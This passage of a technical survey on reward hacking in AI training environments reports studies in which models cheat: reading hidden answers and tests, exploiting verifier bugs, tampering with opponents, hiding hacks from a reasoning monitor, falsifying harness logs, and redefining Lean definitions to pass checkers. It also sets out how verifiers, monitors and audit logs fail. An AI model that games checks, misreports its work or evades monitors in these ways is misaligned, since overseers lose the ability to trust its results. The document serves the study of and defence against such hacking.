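| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate sandbox and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| The same, without checks on patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

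Honest passes hardly fell this time, and the last row suggests that the checks on patches are the reason. Without them, the loop blocked slightly more attacks but lost about a fifth of the honest passes. In one case, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but omitted from the list a file that a new honest solution needed. The fresh solver failed, and the fixer put the file back.

These 102 tasks were favourable ones, because the researchers kept only those that Luna could solve and for which they had honest solutions. They also tested SETA, a collection of command-line tasks that is closest to the environments this report covers because its tasks are automatically generated. On 155 of those tasks, the success rate of unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 5 fell from 90.1% to 35.1%.

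### What a run of failed attacks certifies

Zhong and colleagues' 0% for unhinted attacks on KernelBench comes from 49 attempts by each model. If a single attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%. It comes to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 49 attacks, the bound is 5.9% (the shortcut gives 3/49 ≈ 6%). A verifier that lets through one attack in 20 on average could still block all 49.

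Even a small true rate of successful attacks matters in training. A verifier that lets through one attack in 1,000 would still block all of 49 attacks about 95% of the time. The main training run of Shen and colleagues scored 34,816 rollouts, and if each had a one in 1,000 chance of hacking its verifier, about 35 would succeed. Lowering the upper bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failed attacks, which would cost far more than the environment itself if a generator produces it for a few cents. Attacks on different tasks can be pooled if the tasks share a verifier, which is a good reason to reuse grading code.

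The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, but they weren't, because all 49 came from one model with one prompt. If that model never tries slowing down the reference program, another 49 attempts will probably miss that attack too. The trick with the 93,862-fold speedup is a real example of a flaw that 49 blind attempts missed.

The hinted attacks have a similar problem. If all 133 were independent, they would give an upper bound of 2.2%, but they used only 15 strategies, with about nine attempts at each. If a strategy either always works against a given verifier or never does, the experiment amounts to 15 trials and the bound rises to 18%. The 18% bound also assumes that these 15 published strategies are a random sample of all possible ones, but unpublished strategies are likely to be harder to stop.

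The loop's own "robust" label is much weaker evidence, because it requires only three failed attempts, which, if independent, give an upper bound of 63% on the attack success rate. In a version of the experiment without verifier access or the shared pool, Gemini 3 Flash stopped finding exploits by the second iteration, so the task counted as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then broke the verifier in 61% of its attempts without hints, the same rate as before any repairs.

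The bound also doesn't carry over to attackers with more information. After Zeng and colleagues repaired 53 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed in every attack without hints and every attack with published tricks, but it succeeded 81.1% of the time when it could read the verifier. An agent in training normally can't read the verifier, but it receives a reward after every rollout, and over thousands of rollouts it can learn a good deal from those rewards about what the verifier checks.

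The KernelBench experiment left out that kind of learning. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same kernels against each version of the verifier. They correctly point out that an attacker without feedback would submit the same kernels to every version. But a policy in training gets feedback, so it can change its attacks after a repair.

Whether an attack fails therefore depends on the attacker as well as the verifier. When Rajan replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker and kept the same tests, the share of SWE-bench tasks found hackable rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs.

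### Running repairs on a known correct solution

Many verifiers are sets of tests, and a natural way to repair one is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for SWE-bench tasks and then ran them on the correct fix from each project's developers. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix, so adding them to a training environment would have penalized correct solutions.

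A language-model judge had also read the tests and predicted whether each would block the exploit it targeted. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's positive predictions, and 30 of those were wrong. According to the judge, seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had been.

The remedy is a reference-solution gate, which runs every new test on the correct solution and discards it if the solution fails. The model then tries again. This takes a little computing time and no judgement, and it removes the worst repairs, but a test that passes the gate may still fail to stop the exploit. Among tests that had passed the gate, the judge was still wrong about 16 of 42. A useful test has to satisfy two conditions, and running it can check both:

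the correct solution passes the test, and the exploit fails it

Rajan later applied this rule to data that others had used to train coding agents. In one collection, the method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. So models can write good repairs when execution results determine which ones are kept.

The gate guarantees only that one honest solution passes, which is the same weakness that spoiled the KernelBench run. A test that requires the exact wording of the reference's error message would pass the gate but reject other good solutions. The reference can also differ from the task description. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's model reviewer judged harmless, the agent's repair followed the written description more closely than the reference did. This is why Zeng and colleagues also replay other honest solutions and run a fresh solver. In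 the shop, the solver's optimal plan could serve as the reference, but a developer should also replay a few good months that follow different plans.

### Environments with planted hacks

In all these experiments, someone has to judge whether an attack was a hack. Two studies avoid this by planting opportunities to cheat, so that software can record when an agent takes one.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, wrapped 21 text games in a simulated file system. Depending on the game, it contained the hidden answer, source code with an exploitable bug, the opponent's instructions, or a file through which the agent could insert text into the opponent's view of the game. The wrapper handles every action, so for each planted hack it can calculate

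h(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, otherwise 0

Twelve models each played five series of three games in every environment. On average, they used a planted hack in 17.2% of the series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied widely by type of hack. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of its series. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of its series and tampered with the opponent's view in 5.7%.

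In separate experiments, most models hacked more as the games became harder. Telling them not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models kept their memory across ten games of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each sandbox contained a folder named "admin" that held the task's solution and its tests, and monitoring software logged any access to these files. Five models attempted all the tasks under five levels of warning.

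| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | Hint of a leak | "Do not access solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings shorten the prompts. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic case, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. Four of the models cheated about half as often with that warning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more, so a prompt is no substitute for repairing the verifier.

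The log records exactly whether an agent opened a file, but deciding whether that was a hack takes judgement. Roth and colleagues describe the note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That run is logged the same way as one in which an agent copies the solution without disclosing it. The columns with an explicit prohibition are easier to interpret.

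The method also misses any hack that the designers did not plant, so its rates are minimums. Rates for one type of cheating don't predict rates for others. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other tests, the models hacked 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where they can pass only by cheating, and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four in the planted environments and the least on ImpossibleBench.

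Developers might also use planted faults to test the loop's hacker, though neither study did this. They could put known faults into a sample of shops and count how many the hacker finds. If it misses half of them, its failure to break the other shops is poor evidence that they are sound.

### Whether a fixed verifier can last

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team doubts that hardening a verifier before training is enough, and concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The team argues that a verifier only approximates what people want, and that people often can't state what they want until they see a counterexample. A stronger policy finds more of the approximation's failures, so developers have to keep improving the verifier during training.

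*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in an idealised form of training without random noise, the share of rollouts the verifier accepts can only rise. The result does not limit how many of the accepted rollouts are hacks, so the reward can rise while the model gets worse.

In its main experiment on hacking, the Qwen team used a monitor that searched the record of each coding rollout for suspicious actions, such as looking up the published fix, and penalised them. During training, a model reviewed fresh rollouts and added new tricks to the monitor's list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed using a monitored trick fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

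This is good evidence for monitoring but weak evidence that the monitor has to change, because the comparison run had no monitor. A run that kept the original list unchanged would have tested whether changes were needed. The same monitor also decided which passes counted as clean, so any trick it missed would count as honest work.

The hardening experiments, by contrast, suggest that a fixed verifier can hold up fairly well against a model stronger than the one that repaired it. Verifiers repaired by Gemini 3 Flash withstood many attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and those repaired by Luna withstood most unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 5. But the attackers were only somewhat stronger, and none was learning from rewards. When Claude Opus 5 could see the verifier's code, its attacks still succeeded more often than they failed.

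A verifier with no gap to exploit stays reliable as optimization against it increases. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) generated up to 2,048 candidate programs and picked the one that a verifier scored highest. With a verifier that ran the programs, the chosen program's true quality rose from 0.079 to 0.831 as the number of candidates grew. With a learned verifier, it peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. Both verifiers were fixed during the test. Choosing among candidates differs from training but applies a similar pressure.

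The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. This rules out a universal verifier, but not a correct verifier for one task, such as one that adds up the profit from 30 days of sales that the environment itself recorded.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 coding tasks with built-in loopholes and compared several responses to hacking. In their own method, the policy keeps the reward for a hack, so disguising the hack brings no immediate gain in reward, but a second model then repairs the environment for later rollouts.

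| Response to a suspected hack | Hacked rollouts during training | New tasks solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the policy's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from checks on what the code does | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Exclude the rollout from training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Lu and colleagues argue that hardening a verifier before training misses loopholes that the policy finds only later, and their method gave the best results. But the penalty from checks on the code also almost eliminated hacking, without changing the faulty verifier during the run. A fixed reward can therefore resist hacking for 160 training steps if its checks cover the existing loopholes. These checks suited loopholes the researchers had built in, and a developer facing unknown loopholes would not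 have that advantage.

The penalty from a monitor that read the policy's reasoning failed for the reason the Qwen team gives. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks because the policy had learned to describe them as routine engineering. How long a fixed reward stays reliable seems to depend heavily on whether the policy can change what the verifier checks without doing the task. In the shop, profit calculated from protected sales records should remain a reliable reward through several generations of models, while a judge that reads the agent's monthly report will need regular replacement.

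Repairing a verifier during training carries the same risk of rejecting honest solutions as repairing it beforehand. Lu and colleagues accept a patch only if the suspected exploit now fails and the known good solutions still pass. They prove that a false alarm can't damage the verifier under this rule, but the proof assumes that any permitted patch gives all valid solutions the same result. This assumption was false on KernelBench, where the reference solution passed a verifier that rejected every honest kernel written with load_inline.

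## What an audit trail can show

Before anyone can repair a verifier during training, they have to find the hack. They look for it in the audit trail, the stored record of what happened in each rollout. How much a trail can show depends on what its entries contain and who wrote them. One day in the 30-day shop might produce these:

| Entry | Example from day 9 | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Action with its arguments | Order 20 lamps at 7 each | Environment server |
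| Result | Order accepted, delivery tomorrow | Environment server |
| State change | Cash falls from 640 to 500 | Environment server |
| Explanation | "Stock is low, so I am ordering more" | Agent |
| Grader version | Fingerprint of the profit code | Grader |
| Reward, after day 30 | 0.6 | Grader |

An entry must include an order's quantity for anyone to recalculate the profit. It should also record the grader's version, because a reward of 0.6 means something different after a developer has corrected the value of leftover stock. With the full record, the developer can also regrade old rollouts. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for agent benchmarks that allows this. Its checker uses only a sealed bundle of evidence from each run, so a revised checker can judge archived runs without rerunning the agent.

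One case shows what an audit trail adds to a final result. The task was to match telecom records that belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent developed a method from the records it had. In another, it downloaded the hidden answers from the task's public project page and converted them into the required format. Both runs earned the same reward, and no one could tell from the submitted files alone which agent had copied the answers.

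### Integrity and completeness

Developers often protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in a chain each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

h(n) = hash(entry n, h(n − 1))

Changing a log entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. If nobody else has a copy, the log's owner can alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain without being detected.

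A chain of this kind can show that nobody has altered the entries since the owner wrote them (integrity), but not that the owner recorded everything (completeness). If the shop's agent keeps its own ledger and leaves out a purchase of 140, it can report a profit of 900 for a month that made 760, and the hash chain will still verify because the ledger hasn't changed. The chain doesn't show that the entries are true either, so it will also verify if the agent invents a sale and seals the entry.

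### When records can settle a claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a principle from professional auditing, which is to settle the question and the evidence before looking at the records. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the necessary records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
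- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "The agent ran the shop responsibly" can't be audited because it doesn't specify a period, a rule, the evidence to check, or what would count as a violation. An auditable claim would be that every order from day 1 to day 30 stayed within the limit of 500 set in version 2 of the shop's rules. The supplier's order log would be the evidence, and any order above 500 would be a violation.

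Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if they show that the evidence captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In Zhao's invented example, a person must approve an agent's emails before they are sent, but the firm has lost an hour of its approval log. Whether an email from that hour complied is undecidable, because someone may have approved it.

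The argument about self-kept logs starts from three premises.

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't change that record.
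3. The auditor has only the records. A sound rule returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose two possible histories would leave exactly the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that uses only the records must give both histories the same verdict, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

In the first history, the shop's agent places orders of 200, 300 and 450 and logs them all. In the second, it also places an order of 900 but leaves that order out of the log. The logs are identical, so an auditor who has only the agent's log can never return "supported", even if the agent was honest.

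The auditor needs an independent record in which any oversized order would have to appear. The supplier's log qualifies if the agent can't buy anywhere else. Signing the agent's log or depositing its fingerprint with an outsider doesn't help, because both cover only the entries the agent supplied, and those entries are the same in both histories.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming one. One order of 900 in the supplier's log is enough, even if many other records are missing. In Zhao's email example, a signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the gateway recorded four. The fourth email is still undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

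The proof is convincing within its premises, but the first premise is generous, since an agent can also invent entries. Without that premise, a self-kept log is even weaker evidence, because more histories fit the same log. In the shop, an agent can inflate profit by omitting purchases or inventing sales, so an auditor has to compare the agent's ledger with the outside record in both directions. Zhao requires the same two-way comparison for claims that a log covers every external action, but has not tested the method on real records.

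### The experiment with 28 false logs

As evidence, Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually write the log as well. A harness's own hash chain exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while an outside log exposed all 28.

A modified version of aider, a coding harness, falsified its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification every time. The sandbox kept a separate ledger, in which a proxy recorded all messages between the harness and the model, and a monitor recorded every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the log with the ledger in both directions and found all 28 false logs.

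The hash chain result follows from how hash chains work, so 2,800 runs would have given the same answer. The outside ledger could have failed, but Dai and colleagues describe this test as their easiest because they knew in advance what was false. They also ran harder tests, in which the checking program read one unfamiliar record at a time.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
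|---|---|---|
| New runs with a DeepSeek model, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after more exemptions |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness may legitimately add to its own log. The researchers wrote some of these exemptions after reading the first test's records, so the second test gives the more reliable false-alarm rate.

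They also gave a model the checking rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log worked all 35 times. After a one-line fix that let each recorded message account for only one entry, all 50 attempts in a second round failed.

Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its ordinary logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one other. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

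### The environment server as the independent writer

Zhao and Dai and colleagues write about deployed agents, but the same reasoning should apply to training, where the environment server can be the independent writer. If the shop's agent can place orders only through the server's tools, the server's log contains every order, and the verifier can ignore any ledger the agent keeps.

The server is independent of the agent, but not of the developer who runs it. Someone who suspects the developer of fabricating a month of good results needs a record that the developer can't change. Dai and colleagues obtained one from a model provider, whose stored copies of 708 model calls matched their ledger byte for byte. A developer that trains and runs its own model has no outside provider, so it would have to deposit records with someone else during the rollout.

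A command line makes a complete audit trail much harder to achieve. The Avalon-M1 system records every tool call outside the sandbox, but a call that runs a program named month.py could change 40 files or start a background process that acts an hour later. The log would contain the command but not all its effects.

BenchShield tries to infer each command's effects from the files and network addresses named in its text. It marks anything it can't resolve rather than assuming the command was harmless. It still misses network connections that a program opens through raw sockets, a low-level method that leaves no address in the command.

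Monitoring processes and files captures more, but not everything. The monitor in Dai and colleagues' experiment recorded whether a process reported success, but not what it printed. A monitor that records only changed files would also miss an agent reading the file of the shop's future demand, because reading a file doesn't change it. It could then be impossible to determine whether the agent read the file, which is a good reason to keep it out of the sandbox.

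Zheng and colleagues tested whether evidence from the infrastructure helps identify runs in which an agent used an available exploit. Identification was correct 96% of the time with this evidence, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript. If this was a yes-or-no question, the transcript detector did worse than random guessing, so the size of the gap may reflect a weak detector as well as missing evidence.

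### StoreBench and replayable records

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) presents an environment much like the 30-day shop. An agent uses 29 tools to run an online clothing store for 30 to 365 simulated days. Time advances only when the agent acts, and fixed seeds determine the random events, so repeating the same actions reproduces the store's ledger byte for byte. An automatic test confirms this for every published version.

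Replay can expose some omissions that a hash chain can't. If someone deletes a purchase from the list of actions, the replayed ledger will no longer match the original. But someone who controls both files could delete the purchase and recalculate the ledger. The files would then match while misstating what happened that month, so the list of actions still needs an independent writer.

Each run also has a manifest, a file that identifies what produced the score. It records the version of the source code and fingerprints of the software image, the starting data and the calibration file, which sets the scale for the score. The environment will not start if the starting data have changed, and the grader fails any run with the wrong calibration file. The calibration check prevents scores on the old scale from being mistaken for scores on the new one.

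An attempt with missing or damaged records scores zero, so an agent can't benefit from destroying evidence. Raghuvanshi and colleagues rerun attempts that fail because of infrastructure problems to avoid false zeros.

An audit of the records of 756 early attempts and a search of the code found seven exploits in the reward and two faults that penalised honest agents. In 478 attempts, at least five unmet obligations disappeared without a fine when the episode ended. In another exploit, an agent could list a cheap size that it didn't have and charge more for the others, because demand depended on the median price of all sizes, including those out of stock. One of the two faults was that a return never counted as settled if the agent refunded the customer in instalments.

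Each entry in the catalogue now has a test that runs whenever the code changes. A scripted policy called the exploiter tries the whole catalogue again whenever the developers recalibrate the scores. Its average score is 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for three honest trading policies. Leftover stock counts only at its salvage value, which prevents the full-storeroom trick in the 30-day shop.

The low score is good evidence that the known exploits no longer work on their own, but weaker evidence that they add nothing to competent trading. Adding them one at a time to the best honest policy would test more directly whether they add anything.

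Outsiders can check less than the developers can. Raghuvanshi and colleagues released sample ledgers and the scoring code but withheld the simulation to keep the test tasks secret. Other researchers can recalculate a score from a ledger, but they can't replay the actions to confirm that the ledger is right.

The records also explain some poor scores. In four of nine attempts at the year-long task, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed a background process was running the store, then waited. Those attempts averaged about 0.1, while the five in which it actually ran the store averaged 0.799.

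### How the Avalon-M1 team searched its logs

Zarov and colleagues based their regular audits on one record per session. The record contained every tool result with its reward and metadata, every error, and the reason the session ended. Each kind of check in the audits suited a different fault.

| Check | What the team looked for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run-wide invariants | Several final results, results accepted after the final one, or rewards that are not finite numbers | Faults in how the environment assigns rewards |
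| Health rates | Sessions lost to errors in the environment or platform | Broken environments |
| Signatures | Access to grading files or later code, downloads from code-hosting sites, answer-like text in feedback, and scripts that work through all the tests | Leaks and copied or stored answers |
| Score clusters | Many sessions with exactly the same score | Constant answers |
| Best sessions | What the three highest-scoring pieces of work in each environment actually do | Successful hacks, including unfamiliar ones |

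A program can check the invariants in every session without judging the agent's intent. Searching for signatures also works at scale, but it finds only behaviour that somebody has thought to look for. Examining the best sessions can uncover new tricks. The team rebuilt these sessions from the record of the agents' file writes and edits, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. It reports that many types of fault were first found in rollouts, not in code reviews.

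Rebuilding the three highest-scoring sessions in each of the 147 environments means up to 441 reconstructions per round, or between 0.4% and 4.4% of the sessions. Starting with these sessions is sensible because training reinforces high scores. But this check could miss a hack that turns a bad result into an average one, and a reconstruction based on file edits could miss a change that a program made.

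### Errors by model judges

Language models can read many more rollouts than people can. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched transcripts for four problems, and human graders checked a sample of the results.

| Problem | GPT-5.4: problems found | GPT-5.4: clean transcripts passed | Sonnet 4.6: problems found | Sonnet 4.6: clean transcripts passed |
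|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Success by guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

With these error rates, most of the judge's flags will be wrong when hacks are rare. Suppose an agent had improper access to the answer in 100 of 10,000 rollouts. At GPT-5.4's rates, the judge would find 70 of them but also flag 16% of the 9,900 clean rollouts, or 1,584. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct, so penalising every flagged rollout would mostly penalise clean ones.

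Developers have tried to control the false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge in each environment, so that the judge flags 5% of honest rollouts. In the example, that would still give 495 false alarms for 100 real cases. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, uses simple rules to select suspicious rollouts and then a model judge to discard the false positives. The judge's instructions include a warning that most candidates will be false positives.

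Human labels are an imperfect standard too. The graders who checked the test results could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Mohl and colleagues warn that people can miss violations in long transcripts, and that some cases depend on what the benchmark's designers intended. The models flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench, probably because it deliberately asks agents to find information they should not have.

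A judge can appear to detect a fault for which it has no evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a model judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs that contained them. It flagged the original, correct runs at the same rates because its input was identical in both cases. This is a practical example of Zhao's argument about indistinguishable histories.

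When Mohammadi told the judge to check each step, it found every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. That is a large improvement, although the scripted support desk is much simpler than most training environments.

Even a judge that reads every entry struggles when the log is false. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals.

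| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 0.27 |

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 falsified aider logs that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones. Reading a log more carefully can't reliably reveal an event that left no trace in it.

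### The cost of reading at scale

The calculation for failed attacks also shows how many rollouts to read, once it allows for hacks that the reader misses. If hacks occur at rate v and a reader notices a share s of them, the chance of finding none in n random rollouts is

(1 − s × v)^n

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 clean results from a person who notices 80% of violations. A model that notices half would need about 120. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same model would take about 6,000 rollouts, roughly a sixth of Shen and colleagues' main training run. Every result would have to be clean, so someone would also need to investigate each false alarm.

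*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 audited benchmark tasks at an average cost of about $0.60 each. At that price, reading 6,000 rollouts would cost $3,600, and reading a round of 100,000 Avalon-M1 sessions would cost $60,000. The real cost could be much higher, because each audit typically covered a few hundred thousand tokens, while an Avalon-M1 rollout can contain millions.

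It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checks on every rollout and use model judges only for suspicious cases, top scores and a random sample. Suspicious cases and top scores are more likely to contain hacks, but a developer needs the random sample to estimate how common hacks are.

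## Certificates that a task was completed

An audit trail records what happened in a rollout, but someone still has to judge from it whether the agent did the task. A completion certificate makes that judgment mechanical. It consists of requirements that someone other than the agent set beforehand, evidence that the finished work meets them, and a checker that tests the evidence. The checker must be simpler than the task, because otherwise it would be as hard to trust as the agent.

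### Certifying algorithms

The strictest certificates come from research on algorithms. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a witness with every answer, an easily checked proof that that answer is correct. The checker receives the input x, the answer y and the witness w, and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor as an example. For 84 and 30, the program returns 6 and the witness (−1, 3), because

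6 = −1 × 84 + 3 × 30

The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the answer.

Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after the first releases of two major programs turned out to be wrong despite extensive testing. One of them, which tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, now has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. Another program has 280 lines and a 26-line checker.

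An accepted witness proves that one answer is correct, even if the program that produced it has bugs or has been tampered with, but it doesn't prove that the program's next answer will be right. The checker also needs its own copy of the input, since a program that can change the input can give a correct answer to an easier problem.

### Proving that no plan makes more profit

Suppose the shop stocks x cases of lamps, with a profit of 3 each, and y cases of clocks, with a profit of 2 each. It has room for four cases, and the supplier has only two cases of lamps. The best plan solves a linear programme, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums:

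maximise 3x + 2y

with x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The plan (2, 2) stays within the limits and makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. To prove that no other plan makes more, the solver supplies a multiplier for each of the first two limits, here 2 for the room and 1 for the lamps. Mathematicians call these dual values. Multiplying each limit by its dual value and adding the results gives

2(x + y) + 1x ≤ 2 × 4 + 1 × 2

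3x + 2y ≤ 10

The left-hand side equals the profit, so every permitted plan makes at most 10. The checker must confirm that the plan obeys the limits, that the multipliers aren't negative, that the weighted limits add up to at least 3x + 2y, and that the bound equals the plan's profit. This takes a few multiplications, even when finding the plan took a long search.

Other multipliers may give a looser bound. With (3, 0), the same steps give 3x + 3y ≤ 12, so no plan can be worth more than 12, and the plan worth 10 is within 2 of the best. A solver that falsely claimed a maximum of 9 could not supply valid multipliers for that bound, because the plan worth 10 exceeds it.

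The 30-day shop is harder to certify. Its fixed delivery fee and whole units don't fit a linear programme, so the best dual bound may be higher than the best achievable profit. If the solver works back from the last day, its table of values could serve as the witness. For every day and stock level, the checker would confirm that no order earns more than the table's entry, counting that day's profit and the table's entry for the remaining stock. But this takes about as many steps as calculating the table, so the checker is hardly simpler than the solver.

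McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying if there is a formal proof that it is correct. The witness then consists of the program, the proof and a full record of the calculation. They admit that this construction is impractical, since certificates are most useful when no such proof exists.

### Machine-checked proofs

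A proof assistant is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. In Lean, the one that most AI projects use, a statement is a type, which in programming describes what kind of thing a value is. *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes a platform for such proofs, explains that a proof is an expression whose type is the statement. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks a proof by checking that the expression has that type.

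For formal mathematics, the certificate's requirement is the statement to be proved, its evidence is the proof, and its checker is the proof assistant's kernel. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, so the task can be an open conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove. GPT-6 Astra settled two, one for $218 and one for $247, and the other models settled none.

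The profit bound could appear in Lean roughly like this:

Allowed(x, y) means x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2

Theorem: for all whole numbers x and y from 0 up, if Allowed(x, y), then 3x + 2y ≤ 10

An agent that has to prove a bound of 9 can't do so honestly, because the plan (2, 2) makes 10. But it could redefine Allowed so that no plan is allowed. The theorem would then be true, because it would apply to no plans.

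A checker that compares only types would accept the changed problem, because the change is in the body of the definition. The type of Allowed is still "a condition on two numbers", and the theorem has the same wording.

Stricter checkers close this gap. Comparator, which Adamczewski and Bloom used, requires every definition behind the statement to match a trusted copy. It also rejects new axioms and "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and rechecks the whole submission with the kernel. The checker in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) fully expands the definitions before comparing them, so it accepts different wording with the same meaning.

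Even strict checkers can disagree. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify, which also compares the bodies of definitions, and credited Claude Opus 4.8 with settling 147 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. With Comparator, the total was 144, because it rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs for which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources.

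Stricter checking also takes longer, which matters when a training step produces thousands of proofs. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster checking service. On 1,000 real requests, its median time was under a second, about a tenth of SafeVerify's and a hundredth of Comparator's. It saves time by assuming that the kernel has already checked everything in a submission in the normal way, but Lean code can be written to bypass that check.

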